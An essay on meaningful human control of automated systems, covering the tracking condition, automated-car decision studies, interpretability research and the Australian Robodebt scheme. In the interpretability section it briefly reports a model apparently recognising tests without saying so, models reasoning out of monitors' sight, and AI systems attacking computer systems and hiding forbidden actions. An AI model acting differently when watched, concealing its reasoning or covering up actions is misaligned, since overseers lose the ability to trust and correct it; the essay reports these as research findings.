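Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that tracking concerns normative reasons but think it can still help to attribute responsibility. They describe the head of a research group who lets an AI agent, software that acts for her with little supervision, handle her correspondence. Many of her reasons come from her roles. As a member of her institution she must keep unpublished work confidential, and as a supervisor she must make time for her students. A stranger has no duty to answer her students' emails, though perhaps everyone has some reason to care about confidentiality and education. The reasons she gives the software are therefore relative to her, even if they ultimately rest on reasons that everyone shares.

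This reply narrows the theory. As Baum and colleagues acknowledge, it works only where someone's role supplies the reasons that the system tracks. Their analysis covers one person in charge of the software, but not cases where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. That leaves out many of the conflicts for which an actor map is most useful, such as the one between Uber's engineers, who delayed the car's braking, and its managers, who removed the second operator.

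Even one person's roles can conflict, for instance if her student needs urgent help on the day her funder expects a report. Her employer, funder or regulator may also dictate part of what she tells the software. The software then tracks some reasons that are hers only in the sense that her job requires her to pass them on.

Tracking may also contribute little to the reply. Suppose the software fails to track her reasons and sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person. The colleague who wrote the manuscript can still demand an explanation from her because of her role. If her role is enough to identify her as responsible when tracking fails, it is probably enough when tracking succeeds. The reply then comes close to Veluwenkamp's preferred solution, in which something other than tracking determines who is responsible.

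### The unlawful commander again

These readings lead to different conclusions about the commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon that can't comply with the laws of armed conflict. If tracking concerns motivating reasons, the weapon meets the tracking condition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded, but the commander could then gain control of a weapon by lowering her standards.

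If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails the tracking condition. The danger to civilians counts against the attack whether or not she cares about it, and the weapon can't respond to that danger. She is still to blame, since she understood both the weapon and her responsibility for it. But this is puzzling, because meaningful human control was supposed to ground responsibility, and here someone is clearly responsible without it.

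The puzzle is less serious if we separate her decision from what the weapon did afterwards. Fischer and Ravizza require only that a person be able to respond to good reasons, and she could have obeyed the law and left the weapon in storage, so she controlled the decision to launch it. After the launch, nothing in the system could respond to a child who came into view. She is responsible for that child's death because of her earlier choice, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash.

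On the role-based reading, the weapon fails to track her own reasons, because the laws of armed conflict bind her as a commander even if she ignores them or lowers her standards. This seems the best of the three verdicts, since it condemns the weapon and explains why she in particular must answer for it. It would be less helpful if her superiors had ordered the attack and a ministry had bought the weapon knowing its limits, because the same laws would then have bound several people through their roles.

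### Who may settle the ranking

Even if everyone agreed that systems should track normative reasons, they would still disagree about which reasons are good and how much each matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave this to normative debate and expect reasonable people to differ. Baum and colleagues, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, also expect careful people acting in good faith to give the same software different instructions. Someone therefore needs the authority to rank the reasons, even though others may reasonably reject that ranking.

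Engineers often end up deciding whose reasons the system follows, because they have to write something in the code. Uber's engineers prioritized avoiding false alarms over braking immediately when they made the car wait one second. Unlike a human driver, engineers make such a choice for every car that runs their software. They know best what the car can do, but this doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk a pedestrian should bear.

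Companies can overrule their engineers, but they also want to please their customers. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu in which participants favoured automated cars that protect their occupants no matter what. A company competing for such customers has an incentive to put passengers' safety above everyone else's. Users may share this bias, so they shouldn't decide how the car treats other people. They have a much better claim to decide things that mainly affect them, such as the route home.

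In a democracy, legislators have the best claim to settle conflicts between strangers. They can bind every company at once, and voters can remove them. But they can pass unjust laws, and they can't foresee every situation, such as a car meeting a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. It would make sense for them to decide which reasons take priority when other people's safety is at stake and when a car may depart from a traffic rule. Engineers would then have to implement those decisions, and users could choose freely within those limits.

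Voting doesn't protect everyone a system affects. A car may hit children or foreign visitors who have no vote on how it drives, and a minority may lose every vote. Asking experts doesn't solve this problem, since Suryana and colleagues chose their participants for their knowledge of automated vehicles, not to represent cyclists. Baum and colleagues point out that people can contest what a system does only if they have the resources to object and institutions recognise their right to do so. A cyclists' association might meet both conditions if it could afford an engineer's advice and the regulator had to answer its objections before approving a rule for overtaking.

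## Can tracking be measured?

Once people agree which reasons an automated car should follow, they still have to find out whether it follows them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have scored how well a car's path fits the reasons they think people have, and have asked drivers for their impressions of the car. A good fit or a satisfied driver is not enough to meet the tracking condition, which, like Nozick's conditionals, concerns what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different.

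### Scoring four ways past a cyclist

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned people's reasons into a formula. They applied it to a simulated car stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h. The speed limit is 30 km/h and nothing is coming the other way, but the road markings forbid overtaking. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

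The formula covers three people, with one reason each:

- The policymaker wants the car to obey the road markings. Her score is 1 while the car stays in its lane, and it falls as the car moves into the opposite lane.
- The driver wants to save time. His score is 1 until the car has spent too long close behind the cyclist, and then it falls with every further second.
- The cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. Her score falls if the car comes too close, and falls further if it stays close for too long.

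The researchers calculate these scores at regular intervals along each path and average them. The total for a path is then:

total = B × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three people's average scores, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. B is a "balance function", which is 1 when the weights are equal and lower otherwise.

With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap came first and staying behind came last. Giving the cyclist much more weight favoured overtaking with a large gap, and giving the policymaker much more weight favoured staying behind.

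Some invented scores show how the weights can reverse a result. The totals leave out B for now.

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Overtake | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

If the driver and the cyclist always have equal weights, the result changes when the policymaker's weight passes about 0.53. A small change near that point reverses the car's decision, while a large change elsewhere may not affect it. Suryana and colleagues suggest that one could also infer the weights from a car's path. In this example, a car that stayed behind would show only that the policymaker's weight was above 0.53, so a regulator could not tell whether the company had given the driver and cyclist together nearly half the weight or almost none.

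### Checking the balance function

The purpose of the balance function is to discourage weights that leave somebody out. It compares the actual weights with ideal ones, which are normally equal:

B = (1 − D ÷ L) × M

- D is the typical difference between the actual and ideal weights (the square root of the average squared difference).
- L is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights, which is 0.577 for three equal weights.
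- M is the smallest ratio of anyone's actual weight to their ideal weight.

If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, D is 0.189 and M is 0.2 ÷ 0.333, or 0.6. This gives B = (1 − 0.189 ÷ 0.577) × 0.6, which is about 0.40. Suryana and colleagues report 0.487 for the same weights. Leaving out the division by L gives that number, since (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 = 0.487, so they apparently used a different formula from the one they printed.

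The mistake doesn't change which path wins, but only because B depends on the weights and not on the path, so it multiplies every path's total by the same number. With the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, B is about 0.13, and the totals in the table shrink from 0.88 and 0.65 to about 0.11 and 0.08, so staying behind still wins. The paper says that designers who want strict obedience to traffic law may sometimes have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights to get a different decision. But at fixed weights, adjusting the balance function can't change the decision unless it makes B zero, in which case all the paths tie.

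Such a tie happens when somebody's weight is zero. But if that person's weight rises to 0.001, the tie breaks and the other two people decide the ranking almost entirely. A designer can therefore use the balance function to detect lopsided weights, but it doesn't protect the person with the small weight.

### What the scores assume

The scores measure how well a path fits the reasons the researchers wrote down, which may not be the reasons people have. The policymaker's score, for example, is e^(−0.2d) when the car is d metres over the line. Each lane is 3.5 metres wide, so a car in the middle of the opposite lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores 0.70. A police officer would probably give it zero. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people may think a driver either obeys the law or doesn't.

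A more serious problem is that averaging over the whole path can hide a brief danger. Suppose the car takes 20 seconds to pass the cyclist, and her score is 1 except for one frightening second, when it is 0.2. Her average is still 0.96. This may be partly why the path with the smallest gap came first.

The formula's driver is also unrealistic because he cares only about time. A near miss with the cyclist would not lower his score. Suryana and colleagues interviewed experts and found 13 categories of reasons. The experts thought that a car's occupants also want a comfortable ride and a clear warning before they have to take over. The formula can include more people and reasons, so this is a fault of the demonstration rather than the method, but each new reason needs its own curve and weight.

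Whether the formula relates to tracking depends on how people use it. A car that uses the formula to choose its path will respond when someone with the authority to set the weights changes them. The researchers also suggest that regulators could use the formula to judge a car without seeing its source code. A high score would then show only that the car's path suited the three people on that occasion, possibly by luck.

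### An alarm for neglected reasons

In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, the same team used nearly the same three scores for an alarm that makes a car replan its path. The alarm goes off as soon as any one person's score falls below 0.7. Because it doesn't weight or average the scores, it protects each person better than the balance function does.

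The researchers tested the alarm in a simulation of a car behind a slow cyclist. Without the alarm, the car stayed behind, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the alarm, it followed the cyclist until the driver's score fell below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds, then planned a new path, overtook her, and arrived after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dropped while the car was passing and returned to 1 afterwards.

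This shows that the alarm works as designed, but it is not evidence about real drivers. Drawing on earlier studies of cyclists and drivers, the researchers assumed that a driver tolerates following a cyclist closely for ten seconds. By their formula, his score reaches 0.7 after another 1.8 seconds, so the timing of the alarm follows almost directly from that assumption. If they had assumed 30 seconds, the car would have stayed behind the cyclist much longer, unless her own score had set off the alarm.

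The alarm also has the same threshold for an impatient driver as for a frightened cyclist. When it goes off, the planning software can lower its penalty for entering forbidden parts of the road. That makes sense if the traffic rule is causing the problem, but it is the wrong response if the alarm went off because the car was already on the wrong side of the road.

### What Tesla drivers said

Researchers can ask people for their reasons instead of guessing. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed interviews with people testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software on ordinary roads. The original researchers had recruited 103 users through social media, and 99 of the interviews were usable.

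A program searched the transcripts for words about driving, such as "brake", that had a word like "safe" or "trust" close behind them. The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they counted as tracking the driver's reasons. Adding up their results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and staying in lane gives these numbers of passages:

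| What the driver reported | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Did not trust the car | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never reported feeling unsafe when the car had done what they wanted. But the researchers judged both tracking and the feeling of safety from the same few sentences, so some of this agreement was inevitable. For example, if a driver complains that the car braked too late and scared her, her complaint is evidence of both a tracking failure and a feeling of danger.

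The 13 passages in the top right are more informative because the two judgements differ. One driver felt "very safe" because he nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator and could quickly override sudden braking. If he was right about how quickly he could react, the car and driver together may have tracked his reasons even though the software did not.

Another driver said the car would move into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure because the car had not made the move he expected. It had failed to follow his proximal reason but had served his more distal wish to get home sooner. The same move can therefore count as a failure or a success, depending on which of these reasons is included.

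Interviews can reveal reasons that no engineer has thought of. They are much worse at showing whether a car responds to those reasons, because the drivers could report only what the car did, not what it would have done if they had wanted something else. Drivers who volunteer to test a company's unfinished software and then talk about it may also be unusually fond of it.

### Feeling understood by a car that never adapts

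Researchers can use a driving simulator to compare what people feel with what they do. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and academics, drive along a virtual country road. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that pushed back. The car kept a constant 50 km/h, so they could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles in the face of oncoming traffic.

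Each person drove once without automation and eight times with it. In four of those eight drives, the person and the software steered at the same time, and each could detect or counteract the other's force on the wheel. In the other four, the software steered alone until the person pushed hard enough to take over completely. On every automated drive, the software steered the car toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would crash unless the person intervened. Afterwards the participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

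People reacted faster and kept further from danger when they shared the steering. This supports shared steering, but the researchers used a different signal in each mode to detect when a person responded. That may explain some of the difference in speed.

The ratings were much harder to predict from behaviour. George and colleagues tested 15 predictions and confirmed only one. The more the person and the software steered against each other, the less the person felt that the car understood her intentions. They had also expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings. With so many tests, that could easily be chance (p = 0.014). The confirmed result (p = 0.001) would still be significant after the usual correction for 15 tests.

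But the software followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, with the same settings for everybody, and had no understanding of anyone's intentions. If a participant had wanted to overtake later, the software would still have steered along the same path. A driver who happened to like that path would seldom fight the wheel, and might conclude that the car understood her. Her rating would then measure accidental agreement, which the tracking condition is supposed to rule out.

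George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't prove that a person is in control. Participants also rated their sense of responsibility fairly high in both modes, after the researchers had told them to intervene whenever the car behaved unsafely. It may be easy to make people feel responsible for a system without giving them much ability to control it. The ratings are still useful as a measure of a risk to control, because a driver who wrongly believes that the car understands her may watch the road less carefully.

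### Changing the reasons

An experiment on tracking should change the reasons and see whether the decision changes. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) did this with vision-language models, which take pictures and text and produce text. The researchers showed three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a scene with a cyclist, a double line and an empty opposite lane, and asked whether the car should overtake. Most of the experts they had interviewed earlier thought it should.

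Without a list of human reasons, every model stayed behind in all 30 runs. The researchers then added the 13 categories of reasons from the interviews, with instructions to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest. With these additions, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when they also told it to reason step by step. The smallest model overtook in none of its runs, rising to eight with step-by-step reasoning.

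Next, the researchers kept the list and changed the facts, using the largest model and a scene with an oncoming car. The model overtook the cyclist more often when the car was further away. With nobody behind and no limit on the length of the explanation, the chance of overtaking in their statistical model rose from 12 to 74 percent as the time before a collision rose from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. A vehicle behind made overtaking more likely, a passenger in a hurry made it less likely, and the time already spent behind the cyclist made no clear difference.

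This experiment is much closer to the tracking condition than a score or an interview, because it tests whether the decision depends on people's reasons and whether it depends on the facts. But the researchers always used the same list of considerations. They never tried one that put traffic law above everything except safety, to see whether the model would go back to staying behind. The model may have weighed the reasons, or any long list of considerations may have led it to break the rule. The researchers also never removed one person's reasons at a time, so the experiment can't show whose reasons mattered.

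With the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 93 percent of runs when it could explain itself at length and in none when it had to be brief. This is worrying because the length of an explanation should not affect the decision to cross into oncoming traffic. Suryana and colleagues described the 93 percent as agreement with the experts, but the experts had judged a scene in which the opposite lane was empty.

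It is also unclear which responses should count as successes. The researchers treated the effect of a vehicle behind as a good sign because human drivers feel the same pressure. But pressure from a pushy driver is at best a weak reason to overtake, even if it often motivates people to.

### Measures outside driving

Cars are comparatively easy to test because distance and time are simple to measure and simulators are good. The hypothetical hospital that uses software to sort chest X-rays would have to develop its own version of each step.

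It would start by asking people, including patients, for their reasons. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which is about AI and creative work, reports Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's warning that participation isn't enough for meaningful human control if a system admits only the preferences it can recognise. A patient's wish not to be alone with bad news over a weekend may affect when she should get a result, but it doesn't appear in an X-ray. If the hospital tested only the reasons its software could represent, it would never discover that this one was missing.

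The hospital could then build pairs of cases that differ in one respect. In some pairs the difference should matter, such as a shadow on the lung that appears in only one picture. Other pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether the same patient was standing or in bed for two pictures taken on the same day. Both kinds are necessary because software that ordered the queue at random would often respond to a real difference, but just as often to an irrelevant one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests four language models' verdicts on everyday moral conflicts by changing irrelevant details like the weather or the time of day.

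The test should examine what the software does with the queue, not how it explains itself. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that nearly all their answers used the language of mature moral reasoning, but some models chose actions that didn't match their stated justifications. An auditor who graded the explanations instead of the actions could rate those models very highly.

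Pairs of X-rays test only the software, but the tracking condition also applies to the people. To test the whole system, the ethics committee could change its policy on bedside patients during an exercise with old X-rays, and the hospital could check whether the staff's queue changed and how long that took. If the queue didn't change, the actor map would help to find where the policy had not been passed on or applied. A similar exercise might work for rescue teams. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* proposes using simulations and interviews to measure whether responsibility for a robot's actions traces back to a person, but George and colleagues point out that it leaves out tracking. The simulations could include tracking if the commander changed her priority halfway through, from putting out the fire to searching for people, and observers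 recorded what the robots did.

No such test can cover every situation, and a company that knows which pairs the hospital uses can train its software to pass them. The hospital should therefore keep some pairs secret.

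## Why is explaining the model not enough, and what must institutions disclose?

The invented hospital can test whether its software responds to the ethics committee's policy, but the test won't show who chose the software's goal or who has the power to change it. Technical transparency, which is information about how a model or program produces its outputs, won't show this either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want organisational and political transparency as well.

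### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt a basic definition of explainability as a user's ability to see, study and understand how the system turns inputs into outputs. They argue that explainability in this sense is neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with responsibility gaps.

Explaining the model is not enough because the explanation may come too late, or only a few experts may understand it after long study. An explanation also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the behaviour or knew they had a duty to prevent it. Investigators of the Uber crash could say to a fraction of a second what the car's software had done, but they had to look at the company's staffing decisions to find out why only one operator was in the car.

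Explaining the model isn't necessary for holding someone responsible, because people can be responsible for using something they know they don't understand. A commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can't excuse herself by pointing out that the software is opaque, since that was a reason not to use it. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and a doctor who ignored its known risks would still have been to blame.

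This second half of the argument works better for blame than for giving reasons. A doctor may be clearly responsible for relying on diagnostic software and still be unable to tell her patient why it found cancer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci seem to accept this, because they say elsewhere in the paper that to remain accountable, a doctor must be able to understand how her AI system functions and explain her decision. So their claim is most plausible if it means that culpability doesn't require a full explanation of the model, but accountability to a patient may require a partial one. The doctor might be able to say how often the software is wrong, what she saw on the scan herself, and why she agreed with the result, without knowing what each part of the network does.

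### The best case for explanation

Explanation is most valuable when a model's outputs give a misleading picture of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for putting a language model's internal states into words. One model turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a short text, and a second model tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. The researchers train the two together, and the second can succeed only if the text carries information about the internal state.

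They used the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which, by their interpretation, the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A manager about to approve a release based on good test results needs to know this, because the model may behave differently when it isn't being tested. She couldn't learn it from a chart of the company's departments. If her engineers tell her and she releases the model anyway, the explanation also makes it easier to hold her responsible, since she knew about the problem.

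A reliable explanation of why a model acted as it did could sometimes also show whose influence mattered, for instance when several companies have each given it instructions.

Explanation can supply some of the knowledge the tracing condition requires and some of the evidence an actor map needs, but it can't show whether the engineers passed their finding on or whether the manager had the authority to delay the release. The texts also need checking by other means, because training rewards them for helping the second model recover the numbers, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

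### Where interpretability stands

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to aim mainly at fully understanding their mechanisms. It now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A full understanding has proved difficult, but translating internal states into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

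One reason for the change is that people usually monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that investigators want to know what led AI systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

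Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving particular problems (Smith 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Cammarata is less cautious, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He says ordinary design improvements have made 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons in one kind of image model easy to interpret, up from almost none, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in much larger models. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

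Even if Cammarata is right that engineers will soon be able to explain every neuron in a model, their explanation would leave out the people who chose to build the model, bought it, or ignored a warning about it.

### Organisational and legal black boxes

People often call a model a "black box" when they can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on the legal scholar Guido Noto La Diega, who pointed out that organisations and the law can create black boxes too. In an organisational black box, outsiders can't see who made a decision or how it passed from one office to another. In a legal one, the law allows someone to keep that information secret, for example by protecting trade secrets or cabinet papers.

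Automation can make both worse by moving decisions away from the people whom citizens meet. Stavros Zouridis and colleagues traced how discretion shifted from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, and this shift is one cause of the gap in public accountability. A "street-level" bureaucracy, in which caseworkers deal with citizens directly, becomes a "system-level" one. A citizen can argue with a caseworker but probably doesn't know that the programmer exists. Agencies also exchange and reuse far more data than before, which makes it harder to find out which agency should correct a wrong entry.

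Even very simple software can lead to serious harm when the organisation around it is opaque. One such Australian scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

### How Robodebt worked

"Robodebt" is the nickname of a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, delivered its findings on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview, which is the main source for what follows. All amounts are in Australian dollars.

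The law based a person's benefit on what she earned each fortnight, so that help would arrive when she needed it. The department had long compared the earnings people declared with the annual earnings their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to look further. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients, and asked employers for details if necessary.

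Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The computer prompted each recipient to explain the mismatch online. If a recipient didn't respond, couldn't explain it, or only confirmed the annual figure, the computer spread her earnings evenly across the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the average was too high for the benefit she had received, the computer treated the difference as a debt.

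An example shows what was wrong with this. Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above $150 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
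| Benefit received per fortnight | $500 | $0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |

She earned $26,000 in the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The computer calculates that each benefit payment should have been reduced by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150), or $425. Over 13 fortnights this comes to $5,525, and a 10 percent penalty raises it to $6,077.50, although she owes nothing. If the employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the computer would have averaged her earnings over only those fortnights and calculated no debt.

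People had to prove the computer wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some had moved and never received the letter. The officials who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. A trial in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

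Robodebt's program divided annual figures by 26, so nobody needed interpretability research to understand it. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun as saying that it was "not technically an AI system". He took the commission's main message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. But Human Services also ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff relied on the same annual figures when people didn't respond, and the rule was unlawful in that version too.

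### Who knew what

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, its lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But the department raised its concerns with Human Services in January and February 2015.

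Ministers knew too, at least in outline. LSJ notes that on January 16, 2015, the minister for human services, Marise Payne, received a brief that mentioned the law might need to change. On February 20 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, signed a document that said the law would need to change, and agreed that the two departments should work on it.

By March 3, the warning had disappeared. The officials' proposal to Cabinet said no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25 as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer needed averaging or a change in the law.

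The department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by December newspapers had published many stories about false debts, including one about a young man who had killed himself. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services to explain why averaging gave wrong results. Averaging continued for nearly three more years even though the method was no longer secret, which is strong evidence that technical transparency was not enough.

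The legal advice remained hidden. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began looking into the scheme. Social Services gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which said that officials could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials also handed over the 2014 opinion. They said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the figures, but the original plan had already allowed this. The Ombudsman decided not to question the legality of averaging in his report, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

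The Ombudsman had both opinions in front of him and they plainly conflicted, which complicates the case for disclosure. He needed the instructions that Social Services had given its lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the lawyers had been asked about essentially the same scheme. He also needed to be more willing to disbelieve the department.

Other warnings stayed inside organisations. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly found that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them. In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that the averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the opinion finalised or acted on it.

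Two court cases ended the practice. In the first, Human Services recalculated the woman's debt as zero rather than let a judge decide whether averaging was lawful. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who said in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. Soon afterwards, it settled the second case and accepted a court declaration against averaging.

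### What the inquiries had to reconstruct

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimated that the government had raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 of them and wrote off the debts. It also settled a class action in November 2020 for $112 million, including legal costs, according to BTW Media.

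None of this explained who had been responsible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had to reconstruct how an idea inside one department had reached Cabinet without its most important legal warning. According to its website, it issued 380 formal notices for information and documents, received over 958,000 documents, and heard 115 witnesses. The Goulburn Post quotes the commission's complaint about "woefully inadequate record keeping practices". The commission also blamed the way the government had divided responsibilities between agencies.

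A sealed chapter referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported nearly three years later. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It also found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

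It did not refer anyone to prosecutors. Its findings required only a balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the law barred prosecutors from using key admissions that witnesses had made during the investigation. Eleven years after the events, two people had been found to have acted corruptly, but nobody was facing a criminal charge as a result of the referrals. Better records might have let investigators rely less on what people admitted under questioning.

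Robodebt only partly fits Zouridis and colleagues' account. Discretion did move away from the officers who used to check each file, but it moved mainly to policy officials and ministers. They decided that an average would count as proof, and the programmers seem to have carried out that decision. Anyone mapping control of the system who looked for hidden power only among programmers and contractors would have missed the most important people in this case.

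### What to disclose

The history suggests four questions an institution should answer before using a system that affects people's rights or safety. Answering them for Robodebt shows who might have used the answers.

| Question | Answer for Robodebt | Who could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Human Services officials, for ministers who wanted savings that depended on removing staff from most reviews | Welfare groups, who could have said why people would not respond online |
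| Who approved it, and on what advice? | Morrison authorised further work after a warning that the law would have to change; a Cabinet committee approved a proposal without the warning | Other Cabinet members, Parliament and the Ombudsman |
| Who can change or stop it? | Ministers and the heads of the departments, but not the officers who dealt with recipients | Tribunal members and staff who noticed errors |
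| Who answers to the public? | Two ministers and two departments, each responsible for part of the scheme | Recipients and their lawyers |

An answer to the second question should include the advice against the decision. A record that said only "approved by the Cabinet committee on March 25" would have been accurate but would have left out that advice. The commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that point go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal. It also recommended that a department record its reasons if it decides to leave a legal opinion in draft.

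The third answer should give the conditions under which someone would stop the system. In 2015, Human Services could have committed to suspending averaging if the tribunal rejected it in, say, three cases. Each rejection would then have counted against the whole scheme instead of a single debt. The commission recommended that departments set up systems to bring significant decisions to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish those that matter for social security law or policy.

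The record should include dates and job titles for each role, because the people who answer for a system now may not be the people who approved it, and the public needs to know about both. Institutions must also update the record when the system changes. An entry that was accurate for the 2015 trial would have been out of date once the department put the process online.

Institutions need to provide technical transparency as well as organisational transparency. The commission also wanted departments to explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A plain explanation would have helped the woman in the invented example. If her letter had said that the computer had divided her annual earnings by 26, she could have spotted the mistake at once and challenged her own debt. But she would have needed the 2014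 legal advice to show that the whole scheme was unlawful.

### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish this kind of information in registers. The Netherlands has a national register where public bodies describe their algorithms, and British public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools in a standard format. Registers can also help other officials. If West Fargo's police had been required to list their facial recognition system publicly, Fargo's police executives could have discovered it before the arrest of Angela Lipps.

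A long register can still be incomplete. To check, an auditor would need to know how many systems the public bodies use, and the bodies that fail to register a system are unlikely to volunteer that number. The auditor could instead compare the register with contracts and budget papers, which officials have other reasons to keep accurate.

A register entry can also describe the software but omit the people who control it, as de Troya and colleagues' first map of the Dutch welfare tool omitted the politicians. In principle, a register could easily fix this by including fields for the four questions above.

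A false entry is harder to deal with. Human Services would have written its own entry for Robodebt, and the officials who told Cabinet that the government's method of assessing income would not change might well have told the public the same thing. An outsider would have had no reason to doubt the entry. A register therefore needs someone who can demand the documents behind an entry and penalise an agency that misleads the public.

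People affected by a decision may not know that a register exists, either. Someone who receives a demand for $6,000 will probably read the letter and perhaps call the number on it. The letter itself should say that a computer calculated the amount, how it did so, and how to challenge the result. It should also include a link to the register for anyone who wants to know who approved the system.

### Oversight as part of control

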